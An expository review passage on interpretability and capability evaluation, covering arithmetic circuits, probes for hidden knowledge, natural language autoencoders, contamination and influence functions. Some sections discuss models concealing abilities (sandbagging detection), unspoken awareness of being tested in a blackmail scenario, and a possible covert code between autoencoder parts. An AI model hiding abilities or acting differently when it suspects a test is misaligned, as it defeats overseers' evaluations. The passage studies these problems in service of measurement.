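All sides agree that these networks use circles and a small number of frequencies, so the dispute is narrower than it appears from the papers' titles. Zhong and colleagues' two networks also differ however one describes them. The ordinary network got 0.85 and the fixed-attention network 0.17 on a 0-to-1 scale of how little the right answer's score depends on the distance between the inputs. Whether that makes them two algorithms depends partly on how finely one defines "algorithm".

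### Two-digit sums in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A language model learns arithmetic along with everything else in its training texts, and it is much harder to analyse. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used attribution graphs to study how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They found several paths working in parallel, rather than the obvious candidates of a memorised table or the method taught in school. One path estimates the sum, another works out its last digit exactly, and the model combines the results to get 95.

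This could work because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the rough path puts the sum between 88 and 97 and the other path gives a last digit of 5, the answer has to be 95, without any carrying. The method could fail if the rough range were wrong. A range of 84 to 93, for example, would give 85, which is also what a child gets by forgetting to carry the one. A tester who saw only the 85 could easily mistake it for a slip in the school method. Some of the close carry errors that Bie and colleagues counted could have arisen this way.

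When someone asks Claude how it got 95, it describes adding the units and carrying the one. This description is behavioural evidence about a mechanism, and it conflicts with what the researchers found inside the model. They suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to add "in its head" without that guidance. If so, the explanation is good evidence that Claude knows the school method but poor evidence that it used that method here. Claude might well follow the school method when it writes out its working, because each digit it writes becomes part of the input for the next step.

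### Arithmetic by many heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four open-weight models do arithmetic by examining individual neurons, which are single entries in an activation. Their main results concern Llama3-8B. They gave it bare prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and kept only those it answered correctly. They used numbers up to 1,000 because the model treats each of these as one token.

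They first patched activations from one sum into another, unrelated sum and recorded how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. This located a circuit of connected components. Replacing the activations of everything outside the circuit with averages preserved 96 per cent of the model's performance, measured by the score of the right answer. In the later half of the network, the circuit needed only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent of them.

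Most of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when one of the numbers is even or falls within some interval. No single neuron could produce 158 alone, but their small contributions together give 158 the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to at least one such pattern, which they call a heuristic.

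They then switched neurons off to see whether the heuristics mattered. Removing all the neurons for one heuristic cut accuracy on the sums it covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and hurt other sums less. Some accuracy should remain, because each sum draws on several heuristics. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer, chosen separately for each sum, brought accuracy close to zero. This happened at every stage of training they examined, starting with the first at which the model was good at arithmetic. The heuristics therefore did not replace an earlier, tidier method late in training.

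Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. The interventions are good evidence that the models depend on these neurons, but the claim that there is no algorithm is less well supported. The researchers chose the categories by looking for patterns that people would recognise, and counted a neuron as a match if the overlap exceeded 60 per cent. Neurons for ranges and remainders are also roughly what one would need to build the paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A computation can look like a collection of heuristics when its neurons are examined individually and like a procedure when they are examined together, which is how McCracken and colleagues see modular addition. Nikankin and colleagues also acknowledge that their finding may not carry over to models that read numbers one digit at a time.

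### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues (2025) report a similar gap in physics, where a model predicted orbits well without having learned Newton's law of gravitation.

A planet orbiting a star follows a path very close to an ellipse, so a model can predict its next position by extending the curve through its earlier ones. Newton's law also gives the force on the planet, and it applies to cases that look nothing like a single ellipse, such as a planet pulled by two stars. A test on ordinary orbits can't distinguish a model that extends the curve from one that uses Newton's law, however accurate the predictions are.

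The curve is enough for someone compiling a table of planetary positions, but the missing law matters to someone who hoped the model had discovered physics or who wants to use it on unfamiliar systems. The model might still represent something equivalent to the law in a form nobody thought to look for. The strength of evidence that a network has not learned something depends on how thorough the search was.

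### What a mechanism adds to a good score

The network in the modular addition experiments has only 12,769 possible inputs, and the researchers tested all of them, so they can tell whether it gets the sums right without knowing the mechanism. Knowing the mechanism does let them predict the effects of damaging the network and explain why it succeeded on sums outside its training data.

We can't test a language model on every question, so how it computes its correct answers is useful evidence about how it will do on untested ones. If Llama3-8B adds with neurons tied to particular ranges of numbers, a high score on numbers up to 1,000 is a weak reason to expect success on much longer numbers. The same score would be a better reason if the model applied one procedure to every column of digits. The mechanism doesn't lower Llama3-8B's score on the problems it was tested on, and whether an unfamiliar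 method counts as being able to add is a separate question.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition to test how well people can predict a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs from its internals. The problems come from mathematics olympiads and similar contests. For each problem that a model has solved, entrants must predict whether the model will also solve altered versions. For example, one problem gives the side lengths of a triangle, and the organisers can generate as many variants as they like by changing those lengths. They plan to use at least eight models and 180 problems, with 150 for developing methods and 30 kept hidden for the final test. Their early trials suggest that such changes can mislead even strong models, including GPT-5.2.

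Štefánik and colleagues place the proposal alongside recent attempts by Huang and colleagues (2025) to identify generalisation from a model's circuits, and by Li and colleagues (2025) to identify it from attention patterns. In their own preliminary tests on a reasoning model with eight billion weights, a probe trained on the activations at the end of the question predicted robustness with up to 58 per cent accuracy, against 50 for guessing. A classifier based on signals of the model's confidence as it wrote its reasoning reached 69 per cent. The reported margins are 7.5 and 10 points, and both figures are the best from several types of classifier, so the probe's result is barely distinguishable from chance.

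Neither classifier identifies a mechanism. The one that uses confidence may have learned little more than that the model's less confident solutions are more likely to fail when the problem is altered. A tester might also discover this by having the model solve the same problem several times. The obvious behavioural alternative is to write the altered problems and give them to the model, as the organisers do to check the predictions. Internal evidence would be most valuable where nobody can write the relevant variants beforehand, but its predictions are also hardest to check in those cases.

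Even a detailed account of a mechanism may predict individual failures poorly. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more heuristic neurons were available for the wrong sums, although the researchers had suspected there might be too few. The neurons' total contribution to the right answer was slightly larger in the sums the model got right. The account can therefore explain a typical failure afterwards, as a total contribution that was too weak, but it would not reliably predict which sum will fail next.

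### When several circuits fit equally well

All of this assumes that researchers can tell which mechanism a model uses, but Méloux and colleagues (2025) argue that several circuits can explain the same behaviour equally well. If they are right, finding one good explanation doesn't rule out others.

Redundancy is one way this could happen. Suppose a model has two separate paths for working out the last digit of a sum, and either is enough. One researcher keeps the first path, replaces everything else with averages, and finds that the model still gets the digit right. Another does the same with the second path and gets the same result. Both circuits pass the kind of test that Nikankin and colleagues used, but each is only part of how the model computes the digit. Either researcher could discover this by switching off their path in the intact model and finding that the answers don't change.

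Researchers can also agree about a network's parts but disagree about what they compute. Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of their network's 512 neurons with formulas that could multiply waves for the two inputs together, and accuracy did not change. McCracken and colleagues later found that a simpler formula, which only adds a wave for one number to a wave for the other, describes such neurons well in the first layer. If nobody had thought of the Pizza, researchers might have taken the 75 per cent that the Clock formula achieved on a Pizza network as reasonable support for the Clock.

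The objection is most serious for predictions about unfamiliar inputs. Two explanations that fit every tested sum may predict different answers to a longer one, so choosing the wrong explanation could lead to a wrong forecast. But researchers can test such differences. For example, the Clock and the Pizza give the same answers in an intact network but different ones after researchers strip it to a single circle. If two explanations made the same predictions for every possible input and intervention, choosing between them wouldn't affect our forecasts.

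The objection doesn't affect the results of interventions, which hold whatever we call the algorithm. Any rival account of Nanda and colleagues' network must explain why removing ten directions ruins its performance. Claims that the serious rival accounts share are also fairly safe, such as the claim that the network places numbers on circles rather than looking up answers in a table. The claim that it uses exactly the Clock is much less safe, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' reanalysis shows. For Llama3-8B, the claim that the model depends on many specialised neurons is safer than the claim that it has no algorithm.

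Claude 3.5 Haiku is a similar case. Anthropic's researchers say their method captures only a fraction of the model's total computation, even on short prompts, so the part they missed could include a path that carries the one. We can be fairly confident that Claude's description of its addition leaves out paths it used, but less confident that it includes a path it didn't use.

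## Information inside a model that its answers do not show

A model can answer wrongly, or leave something unsaid, while its activations suggest that it had the information. For example, when asked which company produces the Volvo B58, the open-weight model Gemma-2-9B gives "BMW" a probability of 0.76. The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW has an engine with the same name. A probe on the model's activations ranks "Volvo Buses" first.

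### Facts that a model ranks correctly but does not state

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, use this example in a study of whether models hold more factual knowledge than they express. They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Any method of scoring answers, *S*, then gives the model a knowledge score for a question *q*:

*K* = (number of pairs in which *S*(*q*, right answer) > *S*(*q*, wrong answer)) / (number of pairs)

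Each pair has one right answer and one plausible wrong answer, so a *K* of 1 means every right answer ranks above every wrong one. A scoring method is external if it uses only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, and internal if it can also use activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a higher average *K* than every external method, by a statistically significant margin.

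These are the scores for the Volvo question:

| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" when asked to check it | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

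Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. By the model's probability of writing each answer, "Volvo" ranks above three of the wrong answers but below "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" ranks below all four, so *K* is 3/8. Asking the model to check each answer raises *K* to 5/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, even though it gives every answer in the table a probability below one half and so would reject them all if used to classify each one as right or wrong.

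Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with seven to nine billion weights on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, chosen because the answers are hard to guess. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, added the reference answer if it was missing, and used another model to mark them all. They trained the probe on 2,000 separate questions that the model could answer, pairing its right answer with a wrong one that it also sometimes gave. If they had included questions the model couldn't answer, the probe might have learned to detect whether the model could answer a question, which doesn't help to choose between two answers to the same question.

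The probe's average *K* was higher than that of every external method, for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40 per cent, with 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. A rise in *K* from 0.5 to 0.7, for example, would be a gap of 40 per cent. On 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure falls to 7.2 per cent if the model must also have given the reference answer a probability below 1 per cent.

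This information is hard to turn into better answers. Choosing the sample the probe scored highest out of 1,000 raised average accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. Adding the right answer to the samples raised it to 32 per cent, but that requires already knowing the right answer.

The definition requires the probe to beat every external method, but Gekhman and colleagues tested three, with one wording of each question. The probe also learned from 2,000 labelled pairs of answers, while the external methods used the model as it was. The results are good evidence that the activations contain information about the right answer that these three methods missed, but weaker evidence that no prompt could bring it out.

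Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, suggest that the right prompt may be enough to bring out some hidden knowledge. They used behaviour alone, which let them test commercial models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They gave each model the part of a Wikipedia article that leads up to a fact and asked it to finish the sentence or answer a question about what came next. They counted the fact as encoded if the model was right in more than half of its gradable attempts at either task. They then asked about the fact without the article, in both directions, such as where Oasis played their first gig and which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may be able to answer the first question but not the second.

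The best models had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the 2,150 facts but could not recall 25 to 33 per cent without reasoning first. When models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly. On the conditional account of capability, a model that can state a fact after reasoning was able to state it all along.

Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either of two tests, but counts as knowing it only if it answers all four questions correctly. If it had an independent 80 per cent chance of success on each, it would seem to have encoded 96 per cent of facts and to know 41 per cent, even if the article gave it no help. In practice, results on the same fact are far from independent, so the distortion is probably much smaller.

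### What a successful probe has detected

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the practice of checking probes against random labels. Its probes read grammatical categories, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary has a random category that stays the same in every sentence, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's category.

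A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 per cent on the real categories and 92.8 per cent on the random ones. A simpler linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2 per cent. The two probes seem equally informative if only the scores on the real categories are compared, but the first could have got most of its score by memorising words. Comparing scores on the real and random categories can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, 97.2 per cent against 96.6, but the gap between their scores on the real and random categories was larger on the second, 31.4 points against 26.

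A control that tests a probe on random labels has to preserve the shortcut the probe may be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching an activation from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. Patching works more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the control tasks therefore shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis still did better on the real labels.

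*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises an objection to control tasks. It reports a probe that scored 74.5 per cent on random labels, which would suggest the probe was unselective, although other tests in the same paper indicated the opposite. An activation usually identifies the word it came from, and the word determines its random label. Control tasks assume instead that activations cannot contain random labels, and so attribute any success on them to the probe alone. A high score on random labels is therefore a reason for caution about a probe rather than proof that it is useless.

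A probe can also pass the check but detect a different property from the one its designers intended. A model that strongly associates a singer with the wrong city may give that city as the singer's birthplace in much the same way as it gives a correct birthplace. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) finds that false answers of this kind depend on the same internal components as correct ones, and concludes that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something, not whether the answer is true. Gekhman and colleagues chose their training pairs partly to avoid a related confusion, but they did not test whether an ordinary choice of pairs would have caused it.

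Another possibility is that the probe has detected how hard the question is. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests this by predicting whether one model will answer correctly, first from its own activations and then from another model's. If the other model's activations work as well, the signal is not private to the model that answers. Across the full datasets, a model's own activations gave no advantage. They gave an advantage of about 5 per cent on factual questions where the models disagreed, so there is some private signal, though it is much smaller than a probe's raw accuracy might suggest. Question difficulty is less likely to explain Gekhman and colleagues' result, because they ranked several answers to the same question.

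### Whether the model uses the information

A network can contain information that does not help with the task it was trained to do. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then used a probe to read tense from the networks' activations. The probe scored 82.8 per cent on one typical network, compared with 82.9 on a network trained on the same amount of data with mixed tenses.

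Much of the information came from the networks' pretrained word representations. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random representations instead, probe accuracy for tense fell to between 60 and 63 per cent, where guessing would give 50. A language model is trained on enormous amounts of text of many kinds, so we should expect its activations to contain much information that is irrelevant to any particular answer.

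Testing whether a model uses a property that a probe can detect requires an intervention, such as removing the direction that the probe reads. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts that Elazar and colleagues did this and found that the probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model depended on the property.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested which parts of a single truth probe affect a model's answers. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. Using a sparse autoencoder, they ranked features by closeness to an existing probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to each one. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing features that ranked highly on both changed the answer for 13 to 27 per cent of statements,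 depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked highly only on closeness to the probe changed it for 6 per cent, and removing random features changed it for 1 per cent.

The contrast is smaller than the largest figure suggests. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the shared features changed 12.2 per cent of answers and the probe's own features changed 8.5 per cent. The larger effect of the shared features is also unsurprising, since the researchers selected them partly because the answer was sensitive to them. The more useful finding is that removing the features that best matched an apparently successful probe had little effect.

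A model can also use information that a probe can barely read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the activations for the objects influenced the final count, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the last layer, the probe could easily read the count from the objects' activations, but they no longer influenced the result. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't using some piece of information.

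Removal is a good test for information that affects a model's ordinary answers, but hidden knowledge by definition barely affects them. If someone removed the probe's direction and Gemma still answered "BMW", we would learn very little. Getting the model to answer "Volvo Buses" by changing the prompt, the activations or the training would be more convincing.

### Revealing an ability or teaching it

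If no prompt brings out an ability, testers can train the model briefly on examples of the task and test it again. But this training may give the model an ability it didn't have before.

For isolated facts, the problem is fairly easy to avoid. Training a model on who wrote 500 books gives it almost no information about who wrote 500 unrelated books. If that training makes the model much better at naming the authors in the second set, it probably had those names already and has learned to produce them. The problem is harder to avoid for skills, because examples of addition can teach a method that works on every other sum. If the model solves new sums after training, that does not show whether it could add before.

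Testers can check whether training revealed an ability or taught it by giving the same training to a control model known to lack the ability. Suppose a model fails at adding long numbers, and testers have a control of the same size and design whose developers filtered arithmetic out of its training texts. They train both on the same worked sums and record how many examples each needs to reach 90 per cent accuracy on new ones. If the first model needs 20 and the control needs 20,000, the examples mostly revealed an ability that was already there. If both need about 5,000, the examples taught it. A result in between might mean that the first model already had part of the skill, such as carrying.

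The filtered models that Barez and colleagues describe would make good controls in tests for knowledge of biological weapons, because they resisted further training on the subject. If a comparable unfiltered model began answering the same questions after a few dozen training steps, it very probably had the knowledge already.

The comparison can still mislead if the control model differs from the first in more than its exposure to addition. The control might need more examples to learn addition because it is worse at following instructions, or because filtering its training data also removed a more basic skill that addition depends on. To check for a general difference, testers can train both models on an unrelated task that neither can do and see whether the control again needs more examples. They can also train the first model on examples that show the required format but no addition. If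 its score on sums rises, some of its original failure was due to format.

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* reported that further training recovered abilities that models had concealed, but could also raise the scores of honest models. A rise in score alone therefore does not show that a model was hiding something. The rise has to be larger or faster than in a suitable control, and nobody is likely to have a control of the same size for the largest models.

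### Turning activations into sentences

Probes and further training both require testers to decide in advance what to look for. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary sentences, so nobody has to choose a property first. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and described it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Anthropic researchers have since used it to trace faults, audit models and investigate misreported tool results.

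The method starts with three copies of a model. The target model stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The verbaliser receives one activation, inserted into its prompt where a word would normally go, and writes a few short paragraphs describing it. The reconstructor reads only this description and tries to reproduce the activation. If the result is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the activation's information.

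At first, the verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore ask Claude Opus 4.5 to read many text snippets and write down what a language model might be thinking about at the end of each. They then train the verbaliser to produce these guesses from the target model's activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses.

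Reinforcement learning then replaces the guesses with the verbaliser's own descriptions. The verbaliser earns more reward the closer the reconstructor gets to the original activation, and the reconstructor trains on the same descriptions to get closer still. Both are reducing the reconstruction loss:

*L* = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

Here *h* is the original activation, *z* is the description and *R*(*z*) is the activation that the reconstructor produces from it. To make the loss easier to interpret, the researchers convert it into the fraction of variance explained:

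FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the average activation. Guessing the average every time would give 0, and perfect reconstruction would give 1. The autoencoders typically reach 0.3 to 0.4 from Claude's guesses alone, and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

The loss does not require descriptions to be true or even readable, so the verbaliser and reconstructor could in principle develop a private code in which odd word choices carry the information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meanings.

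They also tested whether the descriptions identify something that affects the model's output. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. In roughly half the attempts, the model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", as intended.

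Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the edit might simply have made that word more likely. In another experiment, the researchers prompted the model for an odd number but indicated a reward for even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers more common, although the edit included no particular number. This is better evidence that the description captured something about the model's reasons, but the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

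### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real use. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, which is easy to detect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the autoencoder to look for suspicions that Claude Opus 4.6 did not write down. In one fictional scenario, the model learns that an engineer is about to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. The model declined to blackmail him in one transcript and never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

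To measure how common this was, they sampled 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls, and generated a description for each. Another model judged whether each description referred to being in a test. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one of its 50 descriptions did. Two researchers judged 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic judge on 97 per cent.

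Counting any one of 50 makes the measure very sensitive to false alarms. If each description has an independent chance *f* of wrongly mentioning a test, the chance of wrongly flagging a transcript is

1 − (1 − *f*)⁵⁰

which is about 5 per cent even when *f* is only one in a thousand. The researchers therefore needed to know how often the method would flag ordinary work. It flagged 2 of 50 internal coding transcripts, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations.

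They treated this as a rough level of noise and looked for evaluations on which the method flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts, which it did on 10 of 16. On 7 of those 10, the model never said that it might be in a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, gives a rate of 26 per cent for SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and 16 per cent for a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding. The rate for ordinary conversations on claude.ai was below 1 per cent.

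Fifty transcripts are too few to estimate the noise level precisely. Two flags in 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 per cent, so a rate just above 5 per cent would be only weak evidence of anything beyond noise. The difference between 26 per cent and less than 1 per cent is much harder to attribute to chance.

On the blackmail test, by contrast, the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than the autoencoder detected it. This is partly because only 50 tokens were sampled from a response of several thousand, and the voiced suspicion takes up only a small part of the response. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also examined tokens right next to the voiced suspicion, and the autoencoder's descriptions of them did not mention a test either. A low detection rate is therefore poor evidence that the model had no suspicion.

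Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is in a test. The researchers instead made three changes that should affect this belief and checked whether the autoencoder's measurements changed accordingly. One of these checks compared evaluations with real use, and it gave the expected result on most evaluations.

In another experiment, they steered the model towards or away from awareness of being tested. They found the steering direction by comparing the model's activations on a prompt that said it was being tested with its activations on a similar prompt that did not. Steering towards awareness raised the measured rate on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it, even on question sets where the model never mentioned a test. However, they added the direction at every layer, including the one the verbaliser reads, so the result shows that the verbaliser can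 detect the idea of being tested when it is present, but not that the idea was there before they added it.

They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. One chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to know what it was. The measured rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance. A sceptic could reply that the rewritten prompts look less like benchmark questions, so the verbaliser may be describing how closely a prompt resembles a benchmark rather than any suspicion on the model's part. Some of the descriptions counted as awareness say little more than that the text matches the format of SWE-bench.

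A simpler approach would be to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the question could prompt the model to put together clues it had not connected while responding, and that the model might not answer honestly. The verbaliser receives only one activation at a time, so it has less opportunity to work out the answer itself. But it is still a language model and could infer more than the activation contains, which a linear probe has much less capacity to do.

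### How far to trust the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measured rates only to compare evaluations or conditions with one another, because the rates are not calibrated. A rate of 20 per cent does not mean that the model thought it was in a test 20 per cent of the time, or that it was 20 per cent confident. Sampling 100 tokens instead of 50 would tend to raise the rate even if the model stayed the same.

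The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text the model was reading, which anyone can check. For the carrot couplet, one description quoted a phrase about wearing a white jacket that was not in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, another named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims were more often right when they concerned the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred across neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

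Claims about what the model was thinking are harder to check than claims about the text, and may be false at a different rate. They could be more reliable, because the activation may represent the model's own state more clearly than the details of an old sentence, or less reliable, because nobody can compare them with the text.

Later in 2026, other researchers used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to test how much the descriptions depend on Claude's initial guesses. In one experiment, they added to every guess a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely within about the first eighth of the run, presumably because a sentence that never changes gives the reconstructor no information about a particular activation.

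They then asked Claude for false guesses. An autoencoder that started from these reached an FVE of 0.68, almost as high as the 0.70 of one that started from ordinary guesses. Yet only 0.7 per cent of its claims were true of the text, compared with 7.6 per cent for the ordinary one. The ordinary one had itself become less truthful during reinforcement learning, down from 21 per cent at the start. The false guesses may have worked almost as well because Claude nearly always quoted the last word correctly even when it made up the rest, and the last word may be enough to reconstruct much of the activation. False statements may also vary with the text in ways that the reconstructor can learn to use.

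This gives reason to doubt that a good reconstruction means the description is true. It doesn't show that the descriptions of Opus 4.6 are equally bad. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 has a lower FVE, 0.61, but about 64 per cent of its claims about themes and 24 per cent of its claims about details are true. The small model's autoencoder was also trained on far less text than the method's inventors used for the same model.

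The results on awareness depend more on the comparison between tests and real use than on the wording of any one description. The same autoencoder produced the descriptions in both settings, so a general tendency to make things up would not explain why they mentioned tests much more often for SWE-bench problems than for ordinary conversations. The autoencoder could still have been responding to text that looks like a benchmark, and a better reconstruction score would not rule that out.

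## What training data can and cannot establish

Training data alone doesn't establish what a model knows or where its answers came from. People can easily infer too much from the data because they can read it directly, whereas they can't tell what an activation means just by looking at it. A model may not have remembered test answers that were in its training data, and an answer may not have come from a document that strongly influenced it. A model may also know something that was missing from the data.

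### When the test answers were in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. It is hard to avoid because developers collect training text from the web, where many benchmarks are posted. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) contaminated models on purpose to measure the effect. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million weights from scratch on ordinary web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH benchmark's test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The models had to write out a solution, and a program checked the final answer.

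Models trained on ten copies or fewer scored about as badly as models trained on none. At around 100 copies, the scores jumped to nearly perfect. For the largest model, 100 copies make up about 2 per cent of the training text.

Schaeffer and colleagues then altered the problems, changing only the wording in some versions and only the numbers, and therefore the answer, in others. On both kinds, the contaminated models did no better than the uncontaminated ones, and none got more than 0.04 per cent right. The contaminated models' high scores on the original problems were due to recall.

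This result is clear, but the models were far too small to solve competition problems. The uncontaminated ones scored almost nothing, so a model could do well only by recalling solutions. A large model might be able to solve a problem and also remember its solution. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't show how the two abilities would interact.

Contamination therefore weakens a score as evidence that a model has an ability, as it did for the model tested on sums from its training texts. But unlike a failed test, a contaminated score is not evidence that the model lacks the ability.

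Finding a benchmark in a training corpus is a reason to doubt the model's score, but it doesn't show that the model would have scored lower without the contamination. A single copy of the test set made most of the models much better at predicting the official solutions token by token. Schaeffer and colleagues extrapolate that no amount of clean training would have made them as good at this. But with so few copies, the models still couldn't produce the solutions.

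A contaminated score can also move in the opposite direction from the ability it is meant to measure. Schaeffer and colleagues trained their models further on MATH's separate set of training problems. The heavily contaminated models became worse at predicting the official test solutions, but in 14 of 17 conditions the further training improved predictions on problems with changed numbers. The models were apparently learning something general about such problems while forgetting the solutions they had memorised.

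### Fresh and altered questions

Testers can alter a benchmark's questions to find out how much of a model's score is recall, but they need a second model for comparison. Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of the original questions right and 70 per cent of the altered ones. Recall might account for the whole drop, or the new numbers in the questions might have made them harder. Testers can check by giving both sets to a model whose training ended before the benchmark came out. If that model falls from 60 to 58 per cent, the alterations added little difficulty, and most of the first model's 20-point drop was probably due to recall. If it falls from 60 to 42, difficulty may explain the whole drop. In either case, the first model's 70 per cent is still good evidence of capability, unless the altered questions were also in its training data.

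The competition that Štefánik and colleagues propose relies on alterations of this kind, which misled even strong models in early trials. This is some reason to think the problem isn't confined to very small models. Writing entirely new questions after a model's training has ended protects better against recall, but makes it harder to know whether the new test is as difficult as the old one.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found a warning sign of contamination that takes less work to check. Temperature controls how often a model departs from its most probable next token, and at a temperature of 0 it never does. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for lightly contaminated ones.

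Recitation is fragile because the model has to get every token right. If it has a 99 per cent chance of continuing correctly at each token, it will finish a 100-token solution 37 per cent of the time and a 400-token solution only 2 per cent of the time. A model that works the problem out can phrase a step differently and still reach the answer. In the experiments, a higher temperature hurt long solutions more than short ones. But if the training data contains enough copies of a solution, each token the model recites correctly makes the next one more certain, and at low temperatures it can recite even long solutions.

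A tester needs only black-box access to try this, but I would not put much weight on the result alone, since random choices can spoil genuine reasoning too. The lightly contaminated models are also a poor comparison, because they scored so low to begin with that no one could have measured a fortyfold drop.

### How an influence function reaches its estimate

Finding a document in the training data shows that the model could have learned from it. An influence function estimates how much difference the document made. The formula for the influence of a training example *z* on a quantity *M*, −∇*M*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*), comes from a derivation that Barez and colleagues set out. Let *θ* stand for the model's weights and *L̄*(*θ*) for its average error on the training data, which training tries to make as small as possible. Now let *z* count for slightly more, by an amount *ε*. Training would then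 minimise *L̄*(*θ*) + *ε L*(*z*, *θ*), and at the lowest point the slope is zero:

∇*L̄*(*θ*) + *ε* ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*) = 0

As *ε* rises from zero, the weights have to shift to keep this equation true. A small shift in the weights changes the first term by *H* times the shift, because *H* (the Hessian) records how the slope of the average error changes with the weights. The second term grows at the rate ∇*L*(*z*). The two changes must cancel, so

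*dθ*/*dε* = −*H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Multiplying this by ∇*M*, the rate at which *M* changes with each weight, gives the formula. It includes the inverse of *H* because the rest of the data limits how far the weights can move in each direction. They can move far where the average error is nearly flat, but only a little where it rises steeply.

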